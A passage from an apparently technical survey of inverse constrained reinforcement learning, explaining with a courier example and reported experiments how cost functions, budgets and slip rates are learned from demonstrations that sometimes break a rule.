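Yue and colleagues prove that, with a hard constraint, the learned cost function keeps the agent from taking forbidden actions in the new environment, whatever the rewards there. The guarantee covers only actions that would earn more reward than the demonstrator's policy in both environments, because the demonstrations give no evidence about forbidden actions that would not have earned more. In four 7-by-7 grid worlds, they raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%. Reward correction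 learned faster in the original worlds but violated the constraint in the new ones, while the cost functions led to policies that matched the expert's reward with no violations.

They found a smaller gap between the learned correction and the learned cost function for soft constraints. With a cost budget of 0.015 in one of the grids, the correction stayed safe as the goal reward rose from 1 to 1.4 but became unsafe at 1.6. The cost function stayed safe up to 2, the highest value tested. But a learned cost function can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the budget is 0.8 and the true cost of a shortcut is 1, ignoring discounting, which scales every term equally. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to rule out the shortcut. If the agent now has a 10% chance of slipping off the shortcut before it incurs the cost, the learned expected cost falls to 0.765, which is within the budget, but the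 true expected cost is 0.9, which exceeds it.

On the blocked HalfCheetah, Yue and colleagues scaled the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the observations. The correction again learned faster at first but failed to keep the robot safe after the change. This test used three random seeds and the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method instead of the improved one.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues carry the correction over to a new environment as a fixed number. Hugessen and colleagues recommend carrying it over as a constraint and tuning a new multiplier there, and they claim that nothing is lost. For the courier, a trip through the square would have a cost of 4.97, and the budget would be a quarter of that, 1.24, which is the old budget of 0.25 in different units. She would then limit herself to one trip in four through the square, whatever happened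 to the ring road. Neither paper reports a test of this. The method also requires the learned term to be a cost, which the definition of reward correction doesn't ensure. A bonus of 5 for the ring road explains the courier's trips just as well as a penalty of 5 on the square, but it can't be turned into a constraint on trips through the square.

### Learning from more than one environment

Explicit constraints can also transfer poorly to new dynamics. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), constraint inference tends to recover all the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than only the failure states. If a one-way street leads only into the square, the courier avoids the street too, and the observer marks both as forbidden. This makes planning easier, because the agent learns to turn away early, but the constraint then depends on the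 local dynamics. If the street becomes two-way, the ban on it serves no purpose. The paper proposes learning one constraint for each of several dynamics and taking the minimum, which would leave only the places forbidden under all of them.

Reward learning has a similar remedy. Earlier work showed that learned rewards transfer between dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations this takes. Its method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then picks the ones that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee holds for transfer to any dynamics, and its rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics were available. The method could extend to penalties, since a penalized reward is still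 a reward, but it addresses changes in the dynamics, not changes in how much each route is rewarded. For those, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a formulation with several tasks, each with its own known reward. It still trains a policy under the current constraint, a step that Hugessen and colleagues would remove.

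## Learning a cost function under a violation budget

An observer who assumes a budget instead of a penalty needs a cost function under which the best policy within the budget behaves like the demonstrator. To test each candidate cost function, they have to compute that policy again. In 2022, Gaurav and colleagues published what they describe as the first method for learning such a cost function. It represents the cost function as a neural network and works with continuous states and actions.

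### A policy step and a constraint step

The method keeps a set Π of policies, which starts empty, and alternates between two steps. As before, J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. In the policy step, the learner finds the best policy within the budget under the current cost function and adds it to Π:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le d.$$

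In the constraint step, the learner changes the cost function:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E, c) \le d.$$

The minimum is taken over the policies in Π, so it gives the lowest average cost among them. The learner chooses the cost function that makes this minimum as high as possible while keeping the demonstrator's own average cost at or below d. If the minimum exceeds d, every policy in Π is over budget, and the next policy step has to produce a new one. The demonstrator's policy always stays within the budget, so each new policy earns at least as much reward as hers. The search therefore starts from the highest-reward policy and moves down in reward towards the demonstrator's.

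The courier with a budget of 0.25 drives through the square on one trip in four and otherwise takes the ring road. The learner sets d to 0.25 and starts with a cost of zero everywhere, so its first policy takes the square on every trip. In the constraint step, it raises the square's cost c_S as high as it can while keeping 0.25c_S + 0.75c_R at or below 0.25, where c_R is the cost of the ring road. This gives c_S = 1 and c_R = 0. The best policy under these costs takes the square on a quarter of trips and earns 7 on average, so the learner matches the courier in two rounds.

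### What the convergence theorem covers

Gaurav and colleagues prove that if the learner solves both steps exactly, the last policy to enter Π generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's. The proof, which relies on a cost function proportional to the reward, needs three assumptions:

- the reward is never negative;
- there are finitely many policies;
- no other policy earns exactly the same expected reward as the demonstrator's.

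The first assumption is mild, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are better, at least when all runs have the same length. Gaurav and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that computers store a policy's parameters to finite precision. In the worst case, though, the procedure goes through every policy before it stops.

The assumption of a unique reward is harder to meet. The courier earns 7 on average, but she would also earn 7 by taking the square on half her trips and the back lane on the other half. If an agent can randomize among three routes with different rewards, many mixtures reach any average between the best and the worst. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the courier's case, although the method still found the right policy for her.

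The theorem doesn't cover the cost function either. Suppose the learner gave the square a cost of 0.7, the ring road 0.1 and the back lane 0. With a budget of 0.25, the best policy would again be to take the square on one trip in four and the ring road on the rest, so the learner can't rule out these costs from the trips. The difference matters if the ring road's reward falls to 4.8. Under the true costs, the courier carries on as before. Under the learned costs, the best policy is to take the back lane on 64% of trips and the square on the other 36%, well above what the true budget allows.

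Running another round after the learner's policy matches the courier's can make the result worse. Once Π contains the one-in-four policy, the learner can't raise the lowest cost among the policies in Π above 0.25, because that policy is the courier's own. The true costs reach this limit, but so does a flat cost of 0.25 on every route, which would allow a trip through the square every day. The observer should therefore keep the cost function that produced the matching policy, not the last one the learner computes.

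### The practical algorithm

In practice, the observer has recorded trajectories rather than the policy π_E, and uses them to estimate the demonstrator's average cost. Searching a growing set for the lowest-cost policy is also awkward to combine with gradient descent, so Gaurav and colleagues replace the minimum over Π with the average cost of a mixture of all past policies. They acknowledge that this gives up the convergence guarantee, though the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

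For example, suppose the town has a north square and a south square, each worth 10, and the courier takes the north one on 10% of trips and the south one on 15%. Π contains two policies, always north and always south. With the minimum, the learner gives each square a cost of 1, and both policies exceed the budget. With an equal mixture, the learner puts all the cost on the north square, which the courier uses less, because a north cost of 2.5 and a south cost of 0 raise the mixture's average cost from 1 to 1.25. The south square is now free, so the next policy goes there. Adding that policy shifts the mixture towards the south, so the learner moves all the cost to the south square, and the north square becomes free. The learner can go back and forth indefinitely.

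Capping the cost at 1 prevents the problem here, because the costs of both squares then rise to 1 and stay there. The network that Gaurav and colleagues use has such a cap because its last layer is a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. When they used only the latest policy instead of a mixture, the learned cost function diverged or cycled on one of their gridworlds.

To keep the demonstrator within the budget, they use a fixed penalty and no Lagrange multiplier. The learner minimizes

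$$-J(\pi_{\text{mix}}, c) + \rho\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(J(\pi_E, c) - d\big),$$

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term vanishes while the demonstrator's average cost is within d and charges ρ for each unit above it. With a Lagrange multiplier, the weight itself has to change during training, and training can oscillate. Gaurav and colleagues saw this on one gridworld: the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint was high at first and then fell, although the cost function still came out noisy but reasonable.

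The weight ρ has to be large enough. When the mixture contains only the always-square policy, each extra unit of cost on the square adds 1 to the mixture's cost and 0.25 to the courier's, so with ρ below 4 and no cap, the learner would gain by raising the square's cost without limit. Gaurav and colleagues tried weights of 1.5, 15 and 150, found 1.5 too weak, and used 15.

Their policy step also avoids a Lagrange multiplier in most of the experiments. The learner first adjusts the policy to lower its cost until it meets the budget, then makes an ordinary update to improve the reward, and repeats. The reward update can push the policy back over the budget, but in their runs the policy stayed approximately within it. For the simulated robots and the lane-change data, they switched to faster existing software that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

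The last change deals with behavior that the learner and the demonstrator share. Every courier leaves the depot by the same street, so the learner's trips push that street's cost up while the demonstrator's push it down, which slows learning. Gaurav and colleagues train a density model, a network that estimates how probable each state-action pair is in the demonstrations. They mark a pair as unlike the demonstrator's if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the demonstrations' mean. Each trajectory is weighted in proportion to its share of marked pairs, and policies whose trajectories contain more marked pairs get more weight in the mixture. This also helps after the learner matches the demonstrator, because the algorithm updates the cost function once more before it checks whether to stop.

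The reweighting can fail when the demonstrator breaks the rule often. If the data contain only the square and the ring road and the density model is exact, the criterion classifies the square as unlike her behavior only if she takes it on fewer than half her trips. If she took it on 60% of them, the always-square policy would get no weight, leaving the constraint step with no policy to contrast with hers. The reweighting helped in the experiments, but Gaurav and colleagues call the improvement minor.

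### Tests in simulation

The simulated tests used two 7-by-7 gridworlds, two versions of CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The constraint for both robots was not to go below position −1. In one CartPole task, the cart had to stay to the right of position 0.2. In the other, it could not push right beyond position 1 or left beyond −1. For each task, Gaurav and colleagues trained an agent under the true constraint, recorded 50 trajectories whose average cost was within the budget, and gave them to the learner.

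They compared their method with ICRL and GAIL-Constraint. ICRL is the hard-constraint method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper by Malik, Anwar and colleagues. GAIL-Constraint adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. In GAIL-Constraint, the learner also receives the known reward, plus log(1 − c) as a penalty.

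The table gives averages over five runs. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the true and the learned cost function over a grid of states and actions. Behavior distance measures how much the learner's pattern of visits to states and actions differs from the demonstrator's. Lower values are better for both.

| Task | Constraint error: GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | Budget method | Behavior distance: GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | Budget method |
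| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Gridworld B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

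The budget method has the lowest constraint error on all six tasks. The true costs are all 0 or 1, so guessing 0.5 everywhere would give an error of 0.25. Six of the other two methods' twelve errors are at least that high. For the two robots, a cost function that allowed everything would have an error of about 0.40, and ICRL's error on Ant is 0.41.

The comparison favors the budget method in one respect. The cart could start in a high-cost region, so even a perfect demonstrator had to break the rule for a while. With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 50 allows about 69 of the 200 steps at full cost, and a budget of 30 allows about 35. ICRL had a budget of zero, which no policy could meet from such a start. Gaurav and colleagues also say that ICRL may need more careful tuning for each task than they gave it.

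On HalfCheetah, ICRL learned a much worse cost function than the budget method but imitated the demonstrator better. Compared with the budget method's robot, ICRL's spent less time at positions below 0 and more above 2, which is closer to what the best policy under the true rule does. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the gap to the budget method's policy step, which failed to find the best policy for a nearly correct cost function. Five runs don't establish that ICRL is better at imitation, because the scores vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4.97 for ICRL and 7.49 for the budget method. But a low constraint error doesn't guarantee good imitation, and a learner can imitate fairly well with a poor constraint.

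In a slippery version of the first gridworld, a little randomness lowered the constraint error and more of it raised the error again.

### Time gaps on German highways

Gaurav and colleagues also applied the method to about 100 car trajectories from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The learned cost depends on the car's speed and the distance from its center to the center of the car in front. All three methods showed that drivers keep a larger distance at higher speeds. At 72 km/h, the required distance was roughly 60 to 80 meters, or 3 to 4 seconds of driving. Near 144 km/h, it was 125 to 150 meters with the budget method, still between 3 and 4 seconds, and 160 to 180 meters with the other two, or 4 to 4.5 seconds.

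Nobody knows the true rule here, so constraint error can't be measured. The evidence for the budget method is that fewer of the drivers' own states fall in its high-cost region and that, unlike both other methods, it doesn't assign a high cost to very large gaps. It is hard to see why a large gap would be unsafe, even if it is rare in the data.

A second dataset contains about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicle in the way. The budget method learned that a car far from its target lane has to move towards it, and that a car within about 2.5 meters of it may move sideways in either direction. Neither of the other methods learned a satisfactory rule. The budget method's rule is sensible, but it's close to the definition of a lane change, so it's weak evidence that the method could find a rule that an engineer didn't already know.

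The researchers set the budget for the HighD data at 0.1, which allows roughly one step at full cost in every ten drives, if that step comes early. They had no way to determine this tolerance from the recordings.

### Why the data can't reveal the budget

For any positive number k, J(π, kc) = k·J(π, c), so

$$J(\pi, c) \le d \quad \text{exactly when} \quad J(\pi, kc) \le kd.$$

The two constraints allow the same policies, so they have the same best policy and would produce the same demonstrations. We therefore can't tell them apart, however much data we collect. For the courier, a cost of 1 with a budget of 0.25 is the same constraint as a cost of 4 with a budget of 1, or a cost of 0.4 with a budget of 0.1. We can learn only the ratio of budget to cost from her trips.

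Gaurav and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by fixing d. It also disappears if the observer already knows the cost, for example that each entry into the square counts as one violation. The budget is then the courier's average number of entries, provided that she uses all of it. If two couriers share an unknown cost function and use their full budgets, the observer can also infer the ratio of their budgets. However, scaling can't turn a budget of zero into a positive one, so an observer who sets d above zero is making an assumption about the rule, not just choosing units.

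Gaurav and colleagues note in a footnote that fixing d loses nothing if the learned cost function can take arbitrary values. Their network has a sigmoid output, so its costs can't exceed 1. Suppose the observer had set d to 0.5 for the courier. The matching cost for the square would be 2, which the network can't output. With a cost of 1 on the square and nothing on the ring road, the learner would take the square on half its trips. The learner can match the courier's one trip in four through the square only if the ring road has a cost of 1/3 and the back lane has some cost too. The courier's average cost is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, as the budget requires.

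The learner has now assigned a cost to a road that the true rule does not restrict. This makes no difference on the original task. But if each run included two deliveries under the same budget per run, two trips on the ring road would have a total cost of 0.67 and exceed the budget. With a budget of d = 1 or more, no cost function capped at 1 can restrict a single delivery.

Gaurav and colleagues ran both gridworlds with budgets of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99. They expected higher budgets to produce a larger constraint error and high costs on more state-action pairs, and they conclude from heat maps of the learned costs that this happened. They give no error figures for these runs. They attribute the result to a looser budget letting the agent visit more high-cost pairs. The cap on learned costs could explain it more specifically. If the demonstrations were the same in all three cases, an uncapped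 network could have kept the same cost pattern and multiplied it by about 3 and 6. With the cap, the learner has to use up the larger budget by spreading cost over more places, as it did with the ring road.

They chose a budget of 0.99 for the gridworlds to rule out any state with a cost of 1. This does rule out a policy that enters such a state on every run, but the budget applies to the average, so a policy that enters one forbidden cell on 99 runs out of 100 and none on the last would still comply. For CartPole and the robots, they chose the budget by trying two values, 30 and 50 for CartPole and 5 and 15 for the robots. One can compare the outcome with a known rule in simulation, but not for the highway data.

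### Recent work on unknown budgets

Some newer methods still leave the budget to the user. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, the user sets the cost threshold for the policy step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknown, and sets the threshold to zero by convention. This shifts the costs rather than rescaling them, and works only because the costs can be negative. For the courier, a cost of 0.75 for the square, −0.25 for the ring road and a budget of zero are equivalent to the old budget of 0.25, since 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) is at most zero exactly when q is at most 0.25. With negative costs, a budget of zero no longer means a hard constraint.

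Li and colleagues learn a cost function from human judgments instead of demonstrations. People compare pairs of trajectories and label each one safe or unsafe, and the labels set the zero point of the cost scale. But a cost function can rank and label every trajectory correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose nine trips each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which exceeds the budget of zero. A learned cost function that gives the last trip a cost of 2 preserves the order and the labels, but its average is −0.7, so the agent would wrongly appear to be within the budget. Li and colleagues argue that the standard preference model makes this kind of error because a first accident often leads to others, which gives a few trajectories very large true costs.

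They correct this by training the learner to give unsafe trajectories a cost above a margin δ instead of just above zero. They prove that, from the same starting point, this always gives unsafe trajectories a higher cost than the ordinary loss does. The correction is therefore in the right direction, but the proof doesn't show that the resulting average is accurate. How strict the learned constraint becomes depends on δ.

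The cost of individual steps can be ambiguous even when the budget and the total cost of each trajectory are known. According to *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), moving cost between the steps of a trajectory without changing its total leaves the set of allowed policies and the optimal Lagrange multiplier unchanged. A learner could assign the cost when the courier enters the square or when she leaves it, and every trip across would have the same total cost either way. But if she later had a delivery to a shop inside the square, the second version would assign no cost until she drove out again.

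An observer who wants only a safe policy can learn one without inferring the cost function. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy to visit states and actions as often as the demonstrator does. Expected cost depends only on these frequencies, so a policy that matches them exactly has the demonstrator's expected cost, whatever the costs are, and meets any budget she met. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also start from safe demonstrations with unobserved costs. Their algorithm scores each state-action pair by combining the expected reward with an assessment of how safe the state is. It aims to balance conservative behavior against high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps. Neither approach gives the observer an explicit cost function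 and budget to apply on a new map.

### Choosing a confidence level

The budget method returns a single cost function without indicating how well the data support it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes a confidence level from the user, such as 90%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. Fewer demonstrations should then lead to a stricter constraint.

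The method defines φ(τ) as the share of people who would judge trajectory τ safe, and represents uncertainty about φ with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. A neural network compares τ with each demonstration and produces fractional counts for and against τ being safe. These counts set the distribution's shape. At 90% confidence, the method replaces φ in the maximum-entropy likelihood with the value that φ exceeds with probability 0.9.

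Suppose a trip by the ring road has 4 counts in favor and 0 against. Starting from a uniform distribution, the value φ at 90% confidence is 0.63, and with 40 in favor it is 0.95. If the cost of a trip is 1 − φ, it falls from 0.37 to 0.05. A tolerance of 0.1 would then forbid the ring road in the first case and allow it in the second. Glazier and colleagues' score ζ, by contrast, doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

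Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with noisy movement, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the share of runs that broke the true rule fell below 30% on four of the robots. All methods struggled on the fifth, a pendulum task, but theirs did better than the others. On a walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both the violations and the reward. At 80% confidence, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations increased the reward and kept violations below 20%. A user can therefore choose a confidence level and collect demonstrations until the policy's reward is high enough.

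The paper presents a violation rate below 30% as consistent with 70% confidence, but the two numbers measure different things. The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, and an agent whose constraint is too lax may still break the true one in only a few runs. A more direct test used 500 trajectories, half of them allowed and half forbidden, and compared the predicted probabilities with whether each trajectory was allowed. On four of the robots, the predictions were better calibrated than those of an earlier method that uses a distribution over constraints, and they were about equally good on the pendulum.

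The user sets the confidence level, as well as the budget. The confidence level covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues list as a limitation that their method, like most others, assumes infallible demonstrators. The network treats every recorded trajectory as an example of allowed behavior, so if the courier once entered the square by mistake, that trip would count as evidence that the square is safe.

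## Demonstrations that sometimes break the rule

Under the hard-constraint likelihood, a single mistaken trip through the square rules out the true ban, because that trip has zero probability if the ban holds.

In an example with only two routes, the square is worth 10 and the ring road is worth 6, with β = 1. The ban on vehicles in the square is real, but 5 of the 100 recorded trips went through it. The usual score for an explanation is its log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the recorded trips. The best possible score is zero.

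| Explanation | Probability of a square trip | Log-likelihood of the 100 trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0.982 | −382 |
| Ban, no slips | 0 | minus infinity |
| Ban, slip rate 0.05 | 0.05 | −19.9 |

If there were no rule, each of the 95 ring-road trips would have had a probability of less than 1 in 50. A ban that is never broken predicts those 95 trips perfectly but makes the other 5 impossible, so the observer has to conclude that there is no rule.

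Scobee and Sastry warn that their method may also learn a looser rule than the true one. Suppose two routes cross the square, one along its north side and one along its south side, each worth 10, and one stray trip took the north route. The method can then no longer forbid the north side, but forbidding the south side still reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 0.68, well above the stopping threshold of 0.1. The method therefore forbids only the south side, and a robot courier that obeys this rule drives along the north side every day.

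Scobee and Sastry avoid the problem by assuming that whoever supplied the demonstrations left out the failures. Removing failures requires someone who can recognize them, and when outcomes are random it distorts the remaining data. Suppose the courier chooses the ring road and the back lane equally often, and police diversions send half of her ring-road trips through the square. With those trips deleted, the ring road makes up only a third of the record, and she seems to prefer the back lane. Scobee and Sastry's appendix corrects for this by multiplying the probability of each action by its chance of avoiding the forbidden states, then rescaling.

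### Adding a slip rate

A more direct repair is to let the demonstrator slip. Let ε be the probability that a demonstrator who accepts the rule breaks it by mistake on a given run. As an illustration, the likelihood becomes

$$P(\tau\mid C,\varepsilon)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{\beta r(\tau)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids } C,\\[4pt] \varepsilon\,e^{\beta r(\tau)}/\bar Z(C) & \text{if } \tau \text{ breaks } C.\end{cases}$$

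Z(C) is the sum over trajectories that avoid C, as before, and Z̄(C) is the same sum over trajectories that break it. With two routes, the probability of a square trip is ε, so the score at ε = 0.05 is 5 ln 0.05 + 95 ln 0.95, or −19.9.

The exact slip rate hardly matters here. The score is −24.0 at ε = 0.01 and −21.5 at ε = 0.1, and ε would have to fall below about 10⁻³³ before "no rule" scored better. This is partly because "no rule" fits the data so poorly. At β = 1 it predicts 98 square trips in 100, so a ban with a slip rate of 0.05 would still score better if the courier had driven through the square on 57 days out of 100.

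An observer who fits ε to the data also has to limit it, because a ban on the ring road with a slip rate of 0.95 predicts the same 5 trips through the square in 100, and scores the same −19.9, as a ban on the square with a slip rate of 0.05.

The formula also treats slips as independent. If all five square trips came in the courier's first week, the score would still be −19.9, but a more natural explanation is that nobody had told her about the ban yet. A model in which she learns of the ban on an unknown day, with every day equally likely beforehand, scores about −4.7 on that record.

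With a penalty of 6.94 on the square, the courier crosses it on 5% of trips, so the penalty also scores −19.9. The slip rate describes the courier and is not part of the rule, so a robot can drop it and always avoid the square, whereas with a budget of 0.05 the robot would cross the square on one trip in twenty.

### What a neural network learns from a violation

Neural versions of the maximum-entropy method avoid the infinite score because they replace the yes-or-no ban with φ(s, a), the estimated probability that a step is safe. In the update that Liu and colleagues give in their 2022 benchmark, the gradient for N demonstrations is

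$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla\log\phi(s^i_t,a^i_t)\;-\;N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The sum over demonstrations raises φ at every step the demonstrator took, including the steps that broke the rule. The subtracted term lowers φ at the steps the learner takes under its current policy π. For the square, the two terms balance when the learner enters it as often as the courier did, so the learner copies her violations at the same 5% rate.

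How far the learned cost, 1 − φ, has to fall depends on how the learner chooses its trips. In theory, it samples them with probability proportional to φ(τ) times exp(r(τ)). The balance is then at φ = 0.00096, where the cost is 0.999 and −log φ equals the earlier penalty of 6.94. In practice, the learner usually maximizes reward within a small cost budget. With a budget of 0.01, a perfect optimizer takes the square on 5% of trips only once its cost has dropped to 0.2. Someone who treats any cost below 0.5 as "allowed" would then let vehicles into the square.

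GAIL-Constraint, the adversarial method from the previous section, is more vulnerable to occasional violations. It adds log ζ to the reward, where ζ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is the demonstrator's and not the learner's. If the courier never enters the square, ζ is zero there and the penalty is infinite. Suppose instead that she enters it on 5% of trips, the learner enters it on all of its trips, and the classifier is ideal. Treating each route as one step, ζ is 0.05/1.05, or 0.048, and the penalty is only 3.0. The square is still worth 7.0 against the ring road's 6, so the learner keeps driving through it on every trip. Even violations on 2% of trips bring the penalty below the 4 points needed to make the learner switch to the ring road.

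Liu and colleagues' survey describes a two-step method by Peng and Billard from 2024 for a related problem, in which the two terms of the gradient conflict on steps that the learner and the demonstrator share. The method first picks out steps that are reliably forbidden, then trains a classifier on those steps and the demonstrations. It still treats the demonstrations as examples of safe behavior, so a violation among them would count as safe.

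### Four sources of violation

So far every violation has been a mistake by someone who accepts the rule. The same 5 trips in 100 could have other causes.

| Source | What happened on the five days | What a robot courier should learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | She missed the turn for the ring road | Never enter the square |
| Deliberate breach | She was late and decided to risk it | Depends on whether her reason was a good one |
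| Random dynamics | Police diverted her off the ring road | Choose the ring road, and accept the diversions |
| Recording noise | The GPS put the van in the wrong street | Never enter the square |

If the cause of the violations has a rate of 5%, each explanation scores −19.9 on the positions alone. The explanations differ in what changes the number of violations. A courier who misses turns does so at a constant rate, and will still be in the square on 5% of days if the ring road drops in value from 6 to 5. A courier who breaks the rule deliberately responds to temptation, so with the penalty of 6.94, the same drop would raise her share of square trips to 12.5%. A courier who never accepted the rule belongs to a separate group of demonstrators.

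The distinction between mistakes and deliberate breaches isn't always clear. A courier in a hurry may both miss more turns and take more risks, so even her mistakes would become more frequent when more was at stake.

When the dynamics are random, it helps to record actions as well as positions, because the courier may have chosen the ring road and been diverted through the square. An observer who knows the probability of a diversion can put it into the model of the world instead of loosening the rule. For the same reason, recording noise belongs in a model of the sensor. If the GPS wrongly places 5% of ring-road trips in the square, a courier who never entered the square would still produce, on average, five square readings in 100 trips.

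### Random actions on simulated robots

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes a test of four neural methods on demonstrations that violate the robots' position limits. Normally the researchers train an expert under the true rule and leave out any run that breaks it. For this test, they made the expert take random actions while they recorded it. On HalfCheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded runs contained a forbidden step.

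The four methods were:

- GACL, which has the same design as GAIL-Constraint;
- BC2L, which trains a classifier to separate the demonstrator's steps from the learner's and uses its output as the constraint;
- MECL, the maximum-entropy method with the neural update above;
- VICRL, their own method, which learns a distribution over φ instead of a single value.

With clean demonstrations, the policies learned with GACL and VICRL never broke the rule on HalfCheetah, while those learned with BC2L broke it in 47% of runs and those learned with MECL in 40%. As the share of violating demonstrations rose, the learned policies broke the rule significantly more often and collected less reward before doing so. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, although its performance dropped significantly when 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule. GACL's vulnerability fits the penalty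 calculation above, because its infinite penalty depends on the demonstrators never entering the forbidden region. Liu and colleagues conclude that designing a method robust to violations remains a challenge for future work.

At best, the experiment tests the effect of mistakes. Random actions are unrelated to reward, whereas a person who breaks a rule on purpose does it where that increases reward. Liu and colleagues didn't test deliberate breaches. Random actions also make the expert less skilled, so some of the damage may come from the lost skill rather than the broken rules.

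The percentages are shares of runs that contain a violation, while the update works on individual steps. HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps. If violations were independent from step to step, a dataset with violations in 20% of its runs would have about one forbidden step in 4,500, and one with violations in 80% would have about one in 620. A robot that crosses the line probably stays there for a while, so the real shares of forbidden steps are likely to be higher. Two datasets with the same percentage could therefore contain very different amounts of forbidden behavior.

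In the later test by Hugessen and colleagues, both methods ended with almost no violations at the same three shares, so the harm in the benchmark may come partly from how its policies were trained.

### A slippery grid

Gaurav and colleagues tested the budget method with random dynamics on the first of their 7-by-7 gridworlds. Each move fails with a fixed probability, and the agent then goes in some other random direction. This slip probability is a property of the grid, unlike the slip rate ε, which describes the demonstrator. The table gives averages over five runs, and the row for a slip probability of zero is the original grid.

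| Slip probability | Constraint error | Behavior distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

A little slipping cut the constraint error to a quarter. Gaurav and colleagues explain that the agent then visits more states, so the algorithm learns to avoid more of them. On a grid without slips, a learner that heads straight through a forbidden block visits only the cells on its path, and only those cells receive a cost. Slips spread its visits over the whole block. Constraint error counts every cell, so assigning costs to the rest of the block lowers the error.

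With more slipping, the demonstrations become noisy. Suppose five steps of the best path run alongside forbidden cells, and three of the eight directions lead into them. At a slip probability of 0.1, the demonstrator enters a forbidden cell about 0.2 times per run, ignoring what happens after a slip. At 0.5 she does so about 1.1 times, which exceeds the budget of 0.99. She would have to take a longer route, and the cells she avoids would no longer match the forbidden ones.

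Even at 0.5, the constraint error had only returned to its starting value. But behavior distance rose at every step, so a better constraint didn't lead to better imitation. Gaurav and colleagues found that policy training also did worse on slippery grids.

The benchmark's robot results are similar. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movement, and the methods were generally robust until the noise reached the largest of three levels. MECL and BC2L even broke the rule less often with moderate noise, because they learned stricter constraints. But stricter constraints are not always more accurate. On the benchmark's gridworlds, which had no such noise, the learned constraints were mostly already larger than the true ones.

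### Bayesian inference over constraints

An observer who can't be sure that every demonstration obeys the rule can weigh several candidate rules against each other. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a Bayesian method by Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown in which each candidate is a set of forbidden states together with a penalty. The method samples candidates, computes how probable the demonstrations are under each, and produces a probability distribution over rules. As long as the penalty is finite, a demonstration that enters a candidate's forbidden states makes that candidate less probable without excluding it. The observer can then use the most probable candidate or an average over all of them.

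The same kind of calculation can be applied to the courier's trips, with a slip rate in place of the penalty. Suppose the observer initially thinks a ban with a slip rate of 0.05 is as likely as no rule. Each ring-road trip multiplies the odds of a ban by about 53, and each square trip divides them by about 20. After one trip of each kind, the probability of a ban is 73%. Another ring-road trip raises it to 99.3%.

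The observer can also treat the slip rate as unknown. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance, the 100 trips score −22.8 under the ban, only about 3 points lower than with a known slip rate. The observer's average estimate of the slip rate is then 5.9%. To avoid absurd answers such as the ban on the ring road, the observer needs a prior that favors low slip rates. With such a prior, the calculation needs no labels on the trips.

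According to the survey, Papadimitriou and co-workers' method works mainly with discrete states, because sampling sets of forbidden states in a continuous space is intractable. VICRL is a version for continuous states, but learning a distribution didn't make it the most robust method in the benchmark's violation test. This isn't surprising, because its likelihood still raises φ at every demonstrated step.

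### Ranked groups of demonstrations

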